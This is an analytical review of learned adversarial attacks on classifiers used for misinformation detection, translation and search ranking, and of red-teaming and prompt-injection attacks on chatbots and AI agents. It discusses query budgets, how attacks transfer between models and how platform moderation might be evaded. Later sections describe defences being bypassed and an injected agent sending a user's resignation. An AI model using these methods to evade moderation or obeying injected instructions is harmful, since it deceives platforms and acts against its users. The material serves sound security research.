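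The bland replacements raise a more serious problem than grammar. A sentence is often propaganda because of its charged language. If a replacement removes the only propaganda technique in the sentence, the victim is right to label it "not propaganda". Some of XARELLO's successes may therefore have changed the correct label, as changing "good" to "bad" can in sentiment classification.

Przybyła and colleagues respond to the concern about non-words by saying that readers may overlook them, citing research that the first and last letters of a word contribute most to recognising it. This is plausible for "hypoclipically", which keeps the original word's first and last letters, but not for "badn", which has a different first letter. It also doesn't apply to "slow" or "work", which are real words with the wrong meaning.

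The evidence on what readers notice is mixed. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues picked out 45% of the altered words in texts they suspected. But they were looking for changes and knew that some texts had been altered, unlike someone scrolling through a news feed.

Przybyła and colleagues suggest four remedies, which would solve different problems:

- Penalising words that don't appear in a dictionary would prevent "badn" but not "slow". It would also rule out "cuases", one of the paper's own examples of an effective change.
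- Checking how probable each short sequence of words is would catch "from the my us", but "that type of work" is perfectly ordinary English.
- Using semantic similarity to choose whole-word replacements addresses meaning directly, but the attacker could then exploit the errors of the similarity measure.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback would reward texts that people approve of. In practice, this usually means training a network to predict human ratings, and the attacker could exploit that network's errors too.

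The strict version of TextFooler gives some idea of how much constraints reduce an attack's success. The grammar checker had little effect, but the limit on word similarity removed most of the attack's success. A dictionary check might reduce XARELLO's success more than the grammar checker reduced TextFooler's, because XARELLO uses so many word fragments.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

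Two attacks are comparable only if they follow the same rules about which changes they may make. TextFooler's paper reported higher success rates than the genetic search had achieved, but its rules were also looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler on 91.1%. Under stricter rules, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search used over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler, so the rules should also limit queries.

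Zang and colleagues did part of this by giving their learned attacker the same substitutes as each search it competed with. Fang and colleagues made all their attacks leave very common words alone and change less than 40% of the words, but BERT-ATTACK had looser rules for replacements. They didn't have to keep the part of speech or meet the minimum cosine similarity, and on sentiment and entailment tasks they only had to avoid antonyms.

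The judges' task also has to be the same. Three studies measured how well TextFooler preserves meaning, and got very different answers:

| Study | Texts | Scale | TextFooler's rating | Position on the scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 88 |
| Morris and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 60 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Short reviews from three sources | 1 to 4 | 2.47 | 49 |

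The texts and settings explain some of the difference, but the question judges were asked probably matters too. Morris and colleagues argue that people asked about "similarity" may rate two sentences highly if they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. Vijayaraghavan and Roy asked about similarity, so their 1.916 may be too generous. Labels seem steadier, since judges gave the original label to 84% of TextFooler's texts in the first study and 86% in the third.

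It would also help to include texts that people altered under the same rules. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced single words fooled the classifier in about half their attempts, with an average of 10.9 queries. In most comparisons, their texts weren't significantly more natural than the machines'. Some of the awkwardness therefore comes from changing a text word by word.

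Average similarity covers only successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can score higher than one that also succeeds on hard ones. In the targeted propaganda test against BERT, adaptation raised XARELLO's success rate from 76% to 91%, while the average BLEURT score of its successes fell slightly, from 0.648 to 0.633. The extra successes may have come from harder texts, or XARELLO may have learned to prefer replacements that change the meaning. Independent judges could help separate these explanations by labelling the altered texts XARELLO produced before and after adaptation, using only originals on which both versions succeeded.

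## Could such an attacker work against a real platform?

Przybyła and colleagues argue that XARELLO makes robustness tests more realistic, because a platform is more likely to let a user send 5 similar messages in a row than 133. Against the BiLSTM, XARELLO needed an average of 5 queries per fact-checking text, while BERT-ATTACK needed 133. But XARELLO's average covers only the attack phase. Before that, XARELLO sent the same victim hundreds of thousands of altered texts.

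### The queries that the averages leave out

Adapting to a fact-checking victim takes 20 passes through 3,200 practice texts, with 5 to 25 steps per text on each pass. The victim has to score the new text after every step, so the total lies between these bounds:

$$3{,}200 \times 20 \times 5 = 320{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3{,}200 \times 20 \times 25 = 1{,}600{,}000$$

The XARELLO paper doesn't report the actual number, but it must be well above the lower bound. That bound assumes that the first change always flips the label, even before the attacker has learned anything, whereas the number of steps per text started close to 25 and fell gradually.

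Against BERT, the adapted attacker then needs 7.4 queries per text, about 139 fewer than the 146.7 BERT-ATTACK needs. Dividing the two bounds by this difference shows that adaptation saves as many queries as it uses after roughly 2,300 to 11,500 attacked texts. The experiment had 405 attack texts, on which XARELLO saved about 56,000 queries, less than a fifth of the lower bound.

The same arithmetic gives quite different results for other tasks and victims:

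| Task and victim | Adaptation steps | Queries saved per text | Texts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, BERT | 320,000 to 1,600,000 | 139 | 2,300 to 11,500 |
| Fact-checking, GEMMA | 320,000 to 1,600,000 | 185 | 1,700 to 8,700 |
| Propaganda, BERT | 292,000 to 1,460,000 | 50 | 5,800 to 29,200 |
| Rumours, BiLSTM | 167,000 to 835,000 | 902 | 190 to 930 |

These figures count every step as a new query. An attacker who stored the victim's answers would need to query each text only once, which could save many queries in the later passes, when the network mostly repeats the changes to which it assigns the highest values. But the figures exclude the tests on 400 held-out texts after each pass, which add between 40,000 and 200,000 steps.

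Comparing with BERT-ATTACK also makes adaptation look more efficient than comparing with raw XARELLO, which needs no training and averaged 74 queries on the same fact-checking texts. Adaptation saves only 67 queries per text over raw XARELLO, so it takes 4,800 to 24,000 texts to make up for the queries used in adaptation. However, adaptation also raises the success rate, which an attacker might consider worth the extra queries.

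### Who could send that many texts?

The cost of adaptation depends on what a query is. At the price and speed that Zang and colleagues reported for Microsoft's sentiment service, adaptation would cost \$640 to \$3,200 and take 4 to 19 days, which a determined attacker could manage.

On a social media platform, a query is a post. Platforms don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user in a short time, but *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* cites companies in the field that give limits between 10 and 100 a day. At 50 a day, a single account would need more than 17 years to make 320,000 queries. A thousand accounts could make that many in about a week, and 1.6 million in about a month.

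Those accounts would be easy to notice, because during adaptation they would send between 100 and 500 versions of each practice text, each with at most five replacements. A platform could look for these clusters of near-duplicates without knowing which ones its classifier got wrong.

Przybyła and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that some spreaders of misinformation are large, established organisations, such as Russia's Internet Research Agency. They believe the agency could learn a great deal about the weaknesses of moderation on major platforms. They also argue that some experience with the current classifier is much easier to get than the full access to its weights that a white-box attack requires.

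This argument is convincing about persistence, since an organisation that publishes for years can spread the effort of learning over many texts, but less so about the kind of experience the organisation would have. A propaganda operation mainly learns which of its posts stayed up, whereas XARELLO learns from the change in the victim's probability after a single replacement. A record of old posts would contain few pairs of texts that differ by one word.

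The paper's own ethics section also weakens this defence. Przybyła and colleagues reassure readers there that most attacks need dozens or even hundreds of attempts, which they consider impossible in practice. A platform that would stop someone after dozens of attempts on one text would also stop XARELLO early in the adaptation phase.

### What else the attacker would need

XARELLO's adaptation phase needs the victim's probabilities, but a platform normally shows its users only what happened to a post. Even that may be hard to interpret if human moderators or other filters were involved. *CAMOUFLAGE* calls access to probabilities unrealistic for deployed misinformation detectors and criticises both XARELLO and the later attack TREPAT for relying on it. The criticism applies to XARELLO during adaptation, but its frozen network appears to need only labels.

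Practice texts are easier to get. XARELLO needs a few thousand texts similar to those it will attack later, but it doesn't use their true labels, because its reward depends only on the victim's predicted label and probability. In the experiments, the practice and target texts came from the same datasets. Most attackers couldn't expect such a close match, though a propagandist could use earlier material from the same campaign.

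A more serious problem is that XARELLO can edit text that a real user doesn't control, such as the Wikipedia evidence in the fact-checking task and other people's replies in a rumour thread. On a platform that looked up the evidence itself, the person posting the claim could change only the claim. XARELLO did best on fact-checking, and the paper doesn't report how many of its successful changes on that task were to the evidence.

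Finally, the victim has to stay the same while the attacker adapts to it. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's value depends on how often platforms update their models, and in their later paper on TREPAT they concede that adaptation might be impossible if updates are frequent. If a platform replaced its classifier every month, an attacker with a thousand accounts might not finish adapting in time.

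Some of what XARELLO learns about a task might still be useful after the classifier is updated, since SDM-ATTACK's word finder stayed effective when Fang and colleagues moved it between datasets of film and business reviews. Nobody has tested this by retraining one of XARELLO's victims and attacking it with the old network.

A platform that tests its own classifier can easily meet all these conditions. Its engineers can see the probabilities, have plenty of posts and can send as many queries as their computers can process.

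### Could the attacker practise on another classifier?

An outsider could avoid most of these obstacles by adapting XARELLO to their own classifier and sending the platform only the finished texts. This works only if texts that fool the outsider's classifier also fool the platform's. Przybyła and colleagues state that adversarial examples "are not transferable" and that platforms probably use newer architectures and private data.

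They cite no evidence for this and didn't test XARELLO's examples on a second victim, although they had three victims for every task. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the paper that introduced BODEGA, in which Przybyła and two co-authors defended their grey-box setting by arguing that platforms tend to build similar models.

In the test by Sabir and colleagues, by contrast, 46% of ReinforceBug's successful examples also fooled other classifiers for the same task. Averaged over the three other classifiers for each task, and with two ordinary searches for comparison, the percentages were:

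| Task | TextBugger | TextFooler | ReinforceBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 28 | 24 | 30 |
| Twitter spam | 31 | 38 | 49 |
| Yelp reviews | 23 | 25 | 35 |
| Toxic comments | 46 | 60 | 69 |
| Average | 32 | 37 | 46 |

So even examples from ordinary searches transferred about a third of the time. Sabir and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are specific to the task and "moderately model-independent".

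The 46% may overstate how well attacks would transfer to a real platform, because all the classifiers for a task learned from the same training data, and a platform's classifier would not share training data with an outsider's. Some of the apparent transfer on toxic comments may also be ordinary error, since one of the three classifiers had a balanced accuracy of only 69% before any attack. The email classifiers were at least 96% accurate, so the 30% for email is better evidence.

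The percentages also cover only examples that had already succeeded. ReinforceBug fooled its own victim on about 30% of texts, so if 46% of those transfer, about 14 of every 100 original texts would fool another classifier. For a propagandist with thousands of texts, that could be enough. So the claim that adversarial examples don't transfer is too strong, but these results are far from showing that XARELLO's examples would fool a platform.

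### Attacks that work within a limit of 50 queries

Several entries in InCrediblAE, the 2024 competition in which BeamAttack competed, attacked misinformation detectors without training an attacker. Some swapped characters for look-alikes, such as 0 for O, while others took replacement words from language models or combined the two methods. Only one asked a large language model to rephrase the text, and it did poorly. According to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, the best methods often changed the text's meaning and could need several thousand queries for a single example.

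That paper, by the team that built XARELLO, presents TREPAT. The attack works like this:

1. Split the text into short fragments, such as sentences or phrases.
2. Have a language model rephrase each fragment.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and separate it into individual edits. In a sentence about food prices, for example, one edit changes "is resulting in" to "has caused".
4. Apply edits to the original text one at a time and send each version to the victim.
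5. Keep the five versions that lower the victim's confidence most, and add more edits to them until the label flips.
6. If the edits run out, rephrase the best version so far and continue.

In step 3, TREPAT discards edits that only add or delete words and edits that alter more than a third of the text. Because it can replace several words at once, it can make changes that XARELLO can't.

Each attack could send 50 versions of a text, a number based on the posting limits mentioned above. The victims were BODEGA's BiLSTM and BERT and two versions of GEMMA, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The competitors were BERT-ATTACK, BeamAttack and a fast version of BERT-ATTACK that saves queries by ranking the words at random. In the 2024 preprint, TREPAT and its best competitor on each task did as follows against the BiLSTM:

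| Task | Best competitor | Its success (%) | TREPAT's success (%) | Its BODEGA score | TREPAT's BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | BERT-ATTACK | 48 | 56 | 0.331 | 0.323 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-ATTACK | 33 | 55 | 0.250 | 0.408 |
| Rumours | Fast BERT-ATTACK | 9 | 27 | 0.045 | 0.210 |
| News bias | Fast BERT-ATTACK | 15 | 29 | 0.100 | 0.262 |

TREPAT's advantage was largest on long texts, where the other attacks ran out of queries before searching much of the text. Its success rates were lower against BERT, at 41% on propaganda, 40% on fact-checking and 16% on rumours. The EMNLP 2025 version of *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* adds tests with other query limits and a manual assessment of the texts. In that version, TREPAT is still superior when queries are limited, especially on news articles.

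XARELLO wasn't in this comparison, but its lower bound of 85%, calculated earlier for fact-checking texts against BERT, is more than twice TREPAT's 40%. However, XARELLO needs at least 320,000 queries to adapt, enough to give TREPAT its full allowance on 6,400 texts. TREPAT is therefore better for an attacker with a few hundred texts, although it also needs the victim's probabilities to choose which versions to keep.

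Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Final article published at EMNLP 2025* (2025) calls the TREPAT article the project's final result, so the team finished with an attack that starts from scratch on every text.

### Attacks that need only ten yes-or-no answers

*CAMOUFLAGE* uses only the victim's true-or-false verdict on a claim, without probabilities, and can query the victim up to ten times per claim. One copy of the language model GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second copy uses the failed attempts to revise the first one's instructions. A rewrite counts as a success only if it changes the verdict and passes four checks, two on similarity to the original, one on core meaning, and one on readability.

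Its victims are closer to real services than BODEGA's. Each is a fact-checking pipeline that looks up evidence and compares the claim with it, so the attacker controls the claim but not the evidence. The test used 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The success rates, in percent, count only claims that the victim originally judged correctly:

| Victim | How it checks a claim | Accuracy before the attack | Best word-level or character-level attack | Rewriting with fixed instructions | Full CAMOUFLAGE |
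|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Web search and the model Qwen2-VL | 71.2 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 30.4 |
| Verifact | Web search and GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 2.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Perplexity | Commercial model with live web search | 86.2 | 1.2 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| ClaimBuster | Older system that matches keywords | 61.0 | 26.6 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

The paper's headline average success rate is 46.9%, but it falls to 30.2% excluding ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster often answered that it didn't have enough information about a rewritten claim, which counted as a wrong answer in the experiment. A false claim that gets this answer isn't marked as false, but it isn't marked as true either.

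The older attacks in the fourth column were at a serious disadvantage because they need probabilities. They had to search for changes on a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar statements, and the results were then tried on the real victims. Their low success rates are therefore also evidence about transfer, since examples made on this small stand-in rarely fooled pipelines built on large language models. This supports Przybyła and colleagues more than ReinforceBug's results do.

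It's unclear how many of CAMOUFLAGE's successful rewrites kept their original label, because the human evaluation covered 200 other pairs of claims, which the team used to set the similarity thresholds. The successful rewrites often used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A statement that something reportedly happened can be true even if the event didn't happen, so a changed verdict may sometimes be correct.

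The rewrites were also 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. When the team had GPT-4o simplify the successful rewrites before passing them to the pipelines, the success rates fell by 40% to 65%. CAMOUFLAGE produced these rewrites without this defence in place, so an attack that faced the defence while generating its rewrites might do better.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, report on the same method under a more general description. Three of the paper's authors also worked on CAMOUFLAGE, and its victims and success rates are identical, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. It does add some useful details:

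- The attack costs about \$0.30 to \$0.50 per claim and takes 45 to 90 seconds.
- The results come from a single run.
- No human judged the successful rewrites.
- The researchers didn't test whether a rewrite that fools one pipeline also fools another.

The new paper also gives confidence intervals, such as 30.35% ± 4.0 points for ICL. These assume 500 claims, but ICL originally judged only about 356 correctly, so its interval should be about ± 4.8 points.

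The two papers draw different conclusions from the same curves. *CAMOUFLAGE* suggests that success might rise further with more than ten queries, while Bethany and colleagues expect a gain of less than two points. Neither paper tested more than ten.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong tool?

*CAMOUFLAGE* objects to reinforcement learning mainly because it needs dense rewards. An attacker that sees only labels has to find successes by chance, which makes its policy updates very noisy. Training can then take hundreds of thousands of iterations, each of which requires a query.

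XARELLO mostly avoids the problem of scarce rewards, because even a failed replacement usually changes the victim's probability and so earns a graded reward. Noisy updates are also mainly a problem for policy-gradient methods, whereas XARELLO uses Q-learning. But it still takes between 320,000 and 1.6 million steps to adapt, so the objection about the amount of training required holds even when rewards are dense.

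With labels alone, XARELLO would lose its graded rewards but keep the reward of 1 for flipping the victim's label. As a rough guide to how often that would happen, raw XARELLO succeeded about once every 86 queries on fact-checking texts against BERT. At that rate, a first pass of up to 80,000 steps would contain about 930 flips, perhaps enough to learn something from. The real number would probably be lower, because practice episodes end after five changes. On news articles, flips within five changes are so rare that labels alone seem to give too little to learn from.

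Bethany and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument and add that learning algorithms can't match their method's efficiency within ten queries per claim. This treats each claim separately, whereas XARELLO's training serves all the texts it will ever attack. But XARELLO averages 7.4 queries per text, which saves at most 2.6 compared with a limit of ten, so it would have to attack at least 123,000 texts to save as many queries as adaptation uses. A higher success rate would have to justify its training.

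We don't know whether it would succeed more often. XARELLO fooled BERT on 99.5% of the fact-checking texts, but BERT was a single classifier, and the attacker could edit the evidence. Neither paper tested XARELLO against its pipelines. A fair test would give both attackers the same victim and the same total number of queries, including those used for training. A survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, lists evaluation under explicit budgets as one of three open challenges.

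## What has been attacked besides text classifiers?

Translation systems, search engines and chatbots don't output a class label that an attacker can try to change, so the attacker has to define success differently. Each definition creates new ways for the attacker to earn the reward without finding a real weakness.

### Translation: a worse output instead of a wrong label

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, measure success by the fall in BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. If $y$ is the translation of the original sentence and $y'$ that of the altered one, the reward is

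$$r_d = \frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(y) - \mathrm{BLEU}(y')}{\mathrm{BLEU}(y)}.$$

A fall from 40 to 30 therefore earns 0.25.

This reward is easy to exploit. In an example from an older attack, two men "playing on the street corner" became two men "playing frisbee in the park". The system translated the new sentence correctly, but a correct translation of the new sentence scores badly against a reference for the old one. Zou and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, a network that reads the altered sentence next to the correct translation of the original and judges whether they still match. The attack works like this:

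1. The agent goes through the sentence from left to right and decides at each token whether to change it.
2. If it does, the replacement comes from up to 12 tokens with similar vectors. The agent picks one at random during training and takes the nearest one during an attack.
3. After each decision, the agent earns up to 0.5 if the discriminator still sees a match.
4. At the end of the sentence, it also earns ten times the relative fall in BLEU.
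5. The agent trains on batches of 50 sentences. If the discriminator rejects all of them, the episode ends early with a reward of −1.

On a 20-token sentence, the rewards for keeping the match total up to 10, ignoring the slight discount, while a 25% fall in BLEU adds only 2.5. These rewards strongly encourage the agent to avoid changes that the discriminator would detect. The discriminator also keeps training, and the process stops when its accuracy is little better than chance.

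Training takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. After that, the agent can alter new sentences without querying the victim. However, the agent starts with the victim's own word vectors, so the attack isn't strictly black-box.

On Chinese-to-English translation, the learned attack reduced a Transformer's BLEU score from 44.1 to 35.5. A gradient-based search that changed 20% of the tokens reduced the score by the same amount. Human judges scored how well the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 0 to 5, giving the learned attack 3.79 and the search 3.88. The learned attack's main advantages are that it is faster once trained and doesn't need reference translations for the texts it attacks.

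Zou and colleagues also attacked each victim with an agent trained on a different one. The other victim was an older recurrent network:

| Translation | Victim | BLEU before the attack | After the agent trained on this victim | After the agent trained on the other victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Recurrent network | 40.9 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| Chinese to English | Transformer | 44.1 | 35.5 | 33.1 |
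| English to German | Recurrent network | 25.4 | 21.3 | 17.2 |
| English to German | Transformer | 29.1 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| English to French | Recurrent network | 32.6 | 22.3 | 19.8 |
| English to French | Transformer | 34.7 | 21.3 | 22.4 |

In three of the six cases, the agent trained on the other victim did more damage than the one trained on the victim under attack. For each pair of languages, the same agent did more damage to both victims, and it was always the one that had changed its texts more. The amount of change therefore seems to have mattered more than which victim the agent was trained on. This test, which the XARELLO experiments lack, gives little sign here that the attacker had learned weaknesses specific to one victim.

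### Search engines: one text that ranks highly for many searches

In *TRAttack*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who wants a text to rank near the top of the results for as many searches as possible. A text at rank $r$ in the top 100 scores $(100 - r + 1)/100$, and a text outside the top 100 scores 0. The reward for replacing a word is the change in this score, averaged over a set of searches.

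TRAttack treats the choice of a replacement as a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning named after slot machines. Each arm has an unknown average payout, and the learner must divide its tries between arms that have paid well and arms it has hardly tested. Each word is a separate bandit, and its substitutes are the arms. When TRAttack chooses among substitutes it has already met, it prefers those with the highest values of

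$$r(s) + \frac{50}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{N(s)}},$$

where $r(s)$ is the average reward that substitute $s$ has earned, $N(s)$ is the number of times the attacker has tried it, and $m$ is the number of tries for that word in total. For a substitute tried only once, the second term is about 1.07 after 100 tries and 0.13 after 1,000. Average rewards can't exceed 1, so the attacker explores at first and later relies mostly on past results.

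A bandit has no state, so a substitute has the same average reward in every sentence, much as each word has one importance score in ReinforceBug. But these averages carry over to the next text, unlike the probabilities in the score-based version of *Learning to Attack*.

TRAttack can be compared fairly directly with BERT-ATTACK, because both rank words in a similar way and take substitutes from the same language model. TRAttack scored higher on all eight simulated search systems with nearly the same number of interactions, though its texts were less fluent. The gains were 3 to 8 percentage points on the two older kinds of ranking model but only 1 to 2 points on the two pretrained kinds.

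In one example, a text about making pictures out of words rose from 79th to 3rd place in a search about making ice cream. Song and colleagues have a language model add a sentence to short texts and then alter only that sentence, to protect the original meaning. In the published examples, the added sentences are badly garbled.

They also tested ten texts on each of two commercial services, from Tencent and Baidu. With about 1,700 interactions, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.56 on Tencent's service and from 0.41 to 0.66 on Baidu's. If an interaction means one altered text, the number of searches is even higher, because the attacker has to check the text's rank in every search. On a live search engine, the attacker would also have to wait for the engine to index each new version.

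### Fake-news detectors: changing who shares a story

Some fake-news detectors use information about who shares a story as well as its text. They represent users and posts as points in a graph and connect each user to every post they have shared. A graph neural network then classifies each post, partly based on the users connected to it and the other posts those users have shared.

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, attack these detectors without changing the text of any story. Their attacker can only make accounts share more posts. In the main experiments, accounts that have already shared a fake story then share credible ones, which makes the fake story look more credible too. Sharing doesn't change whether a story is false, so no one has to recheck its true label.

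Three agents use Q-learning to control different kinds of accounts. On the smaller dataset, stories checked by the site PolitiFact, they control:

- 100 bots, with almost no history and one new share each.
- 50 "cyborg" accounts, which people and programs run together, with three new shares each.
- 20 paid workers, who have shared only real news, with five new shares each.

The agents can add 350 new shares to a graph that already has more than a million. After they have used their allowance, they all receive 1 if a substitute model with the same architecture as the detector misclassifies the target post, and −1 if it doesn't.

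The table gives the percentage of fake stories that three standard kinds of graph network misclassified. The second dataset consists of celebrity news checked by GossipCop:

| Dataset | Attack | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Random new shares | 14 | 45 | 13 |
| PolitiFact | Best single kind of account | 17 | 91 | 18 |
| PolitiFact | All three kinds together | 33 | 92 | 28 |
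| GossipCop | Random new shares | 6 | 28 | 25 |
| GossipCop | Best single kind of account | 18 | 52 | 32 |
| GossipCop | All three kinds together | 21 | 64 | 36 |

Learning clearly helped against GCN, but cooperation added only one point on PolitiFact. The combined attack may also have had more shares to use than any single group. The percentages may include errors the detectors made before any attack, since GAT was already wrong about 14% of the PolitiFact posts.

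Wang and colleagues report gains over random shares on PolitiFact (51% to 58%) and GossipCop (44% to 250%), but they calculate the two sets of gains differently. They divide the increase in success rate by the new rate for PolitiFact and by the old rate for GossipCop. Dividing by the old rate would make the PolitiFact gains 104% to 136%.

Popular stories were much harder to attack, because a few extra connections matter less when a story already has many. With paid workers alone, the success rate against GCN on PolitiFact fell from 30% for stories with fewer than ten shares to 6% for those with at least 100.

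### Language models: free prompts and an automatic judge

When the victim is a chatbot, the attacker can write any prompt. It doesn't have to stay close to an original text, and usually there isn't one. A judge, typically another model, scores the victim's reply, and this score is the reward. Developers call this kind of testing red teaming.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a 280-billion-parameter language model to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller classifier estimated the probability $p$ that the reply was offensive, and the reward was $-\log(1-p)$. The reward rises with $p$, from 0.69 at 50% to 4.6 at 99%.

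Without any training, the attacker generated half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. After supervised training on the successful questions, followed by reinforcement learning, the rate exceeded 40%. But 78% of the questions in that test contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on one kind of question that worked.

An attacker that writes its own prompts, rather than editing a given text, can succeed with the same prompt every time, so a tester learns about one weakness and misses the others. Perez and colleagues limited this repetition by penalizing the attacker for moving away from its initial model. A stronger penalty produced more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. Attacks on classifiers largely avoid the problem because each new original text forces the attacker to find a new change.

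Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, reward novelty directly. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the victim's reply and $z$ the attacker's own instructions, their attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{KL} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x).$$

$R(y)$ is the judge's score, and $D_{KL}$ is the penalty for moving away from ordinary language. The third term rewards the attacker for keeping its choices random. The last term gives a higher reward to prompts that differ from all earlier ones, so a prompt earns less when the attacker repeats it. Without this term, the attacker could still choose at random from a few old prompts. One version of $B_i$ compares word sequences, and the other compares sentence vectors.

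When the victim was GPT-2 and the task was to continue a text, this attacker provoked about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were also more varied and provoked more toxic replies. Hong and colleagues also compared it with an attacker rewarded for getting varied replies from the victim. That attacker's prompts varied less, since reused prompts can still produce varied replies.

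### Twelve defences and an attacker that reads about them

By 2025, developers were protecting language models with special instructions, extra training and separate detectors. Most of these defences target either jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, or prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads.

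In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They used reinforcement learning on four of the defences, and an evolutionary search and human testers on the other eight.

The attacker was a language model without safety training. In each session it made five attempts on one task, and after each attempt it received the victim's output and a score. The best score counted as the session's result. The team ran 32 sessions per task and updated the attacker with GRPO, the group-based method also used to train StealthRL.

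| Defence | How it works | Result of the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised text to the prompt | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injections | Success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input | Bypassed in every case |

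The attacker was adaptive in both senses, since it learned from the victim's responses and also received, in advance, the section of each paper that explains how the defence works. The results show that an attacker with this information can break the defences, but not how much of its success came from the information rather than the training.

There is some evidence that training helped. Nasr and colleagues report that the attacker did badly at first but improved greatly after a few rounds. Against Data Sentinel, the score jumped once the attacker found a few partial successes to refine. But a gradient-based attack reached 96% against RPO, so reinforcement learning may not have been necessary there. The team doesn't compare the learned attacker with the evolutionary search on the same defence.

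More than 500 people also competed to attack the defended models, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the challenges, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because only one of them had to succeed on each challenge.

### Learned attacks on AI agents

Prompt injection matters more when the victim is an agent, a language model that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains a language model to write injections and tests them on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Each token the attacker writes counts as one action, as in the text generators that attack classifiers. The reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the agent followed the injected instruction and whether it also completed the user's original task.

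The second part of this reward partly replaces the old requirement to preserve meaning. If an agent abandons the user's task, the user is more likely to notice the attack. But an outside attacker often can't see whether the agent completed the task, so this reward is better suited to developers testing their own systems.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which a defence withstood RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attacker. A model with 8 billion parameters had to open a recipe page, and the web content included an instruction to transfer money. Neither the ordinary model nor a specially trained version obeyed the benchmark's original instruction. After 20 epochs, RL-Hammer succeeded against the ordinary model but not the trained one. This is a single case, and a longer or better-informed attack might succeed.

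Developers have also started to train their own attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one trained against the agent in the company's web browser. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the victim and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat this several times. It gets much better feedback than an outsider's attacker would, because outsiders can't see the victim's full reasoning.

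According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, including attacks that take tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against such attacks.

The company doesn't give success rates, the number of attempts or a comparison with an untrained attacker. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the security update had measurably reduced successful injections. The account is good evidence that a developer finds the method useful, but it doesn't show how vulnerable the agent was before or after the update.

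### Which findings about classifiers carry over?

Sparse rewards are still a problem. With GRPO, if every attempt in a group fails and earns 0, no attempt is better than the group's average and the attacker learns nothing. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 28\%$$

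for groups of 8 and 32. Most groups would therefore be wasted. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker against prompt-injection defences with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, examines the limits of standard GRPO in this setting.

Nasr and colleagues avoid the problem by using graded scores, based partly on the probability the victim assigns to the words the attacker wants. For Data Sentinel, the score also includes the probability of the secret key. Their learned attacks are therefore score-based, like XARELLO's adaptation phase. Training would be harder for an attacker who sees only the victim's replies.

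OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle sparse, delayed rewards, whereas *CAMOUFLAGE* rejects it for needing dense ones. Both choices make sense given what each attacker can observe. OpenAI can read its own agent's reasoning and run the agent as often as its computing power allows, while CAMOUFLAGE gets only ten verdicts per claim.

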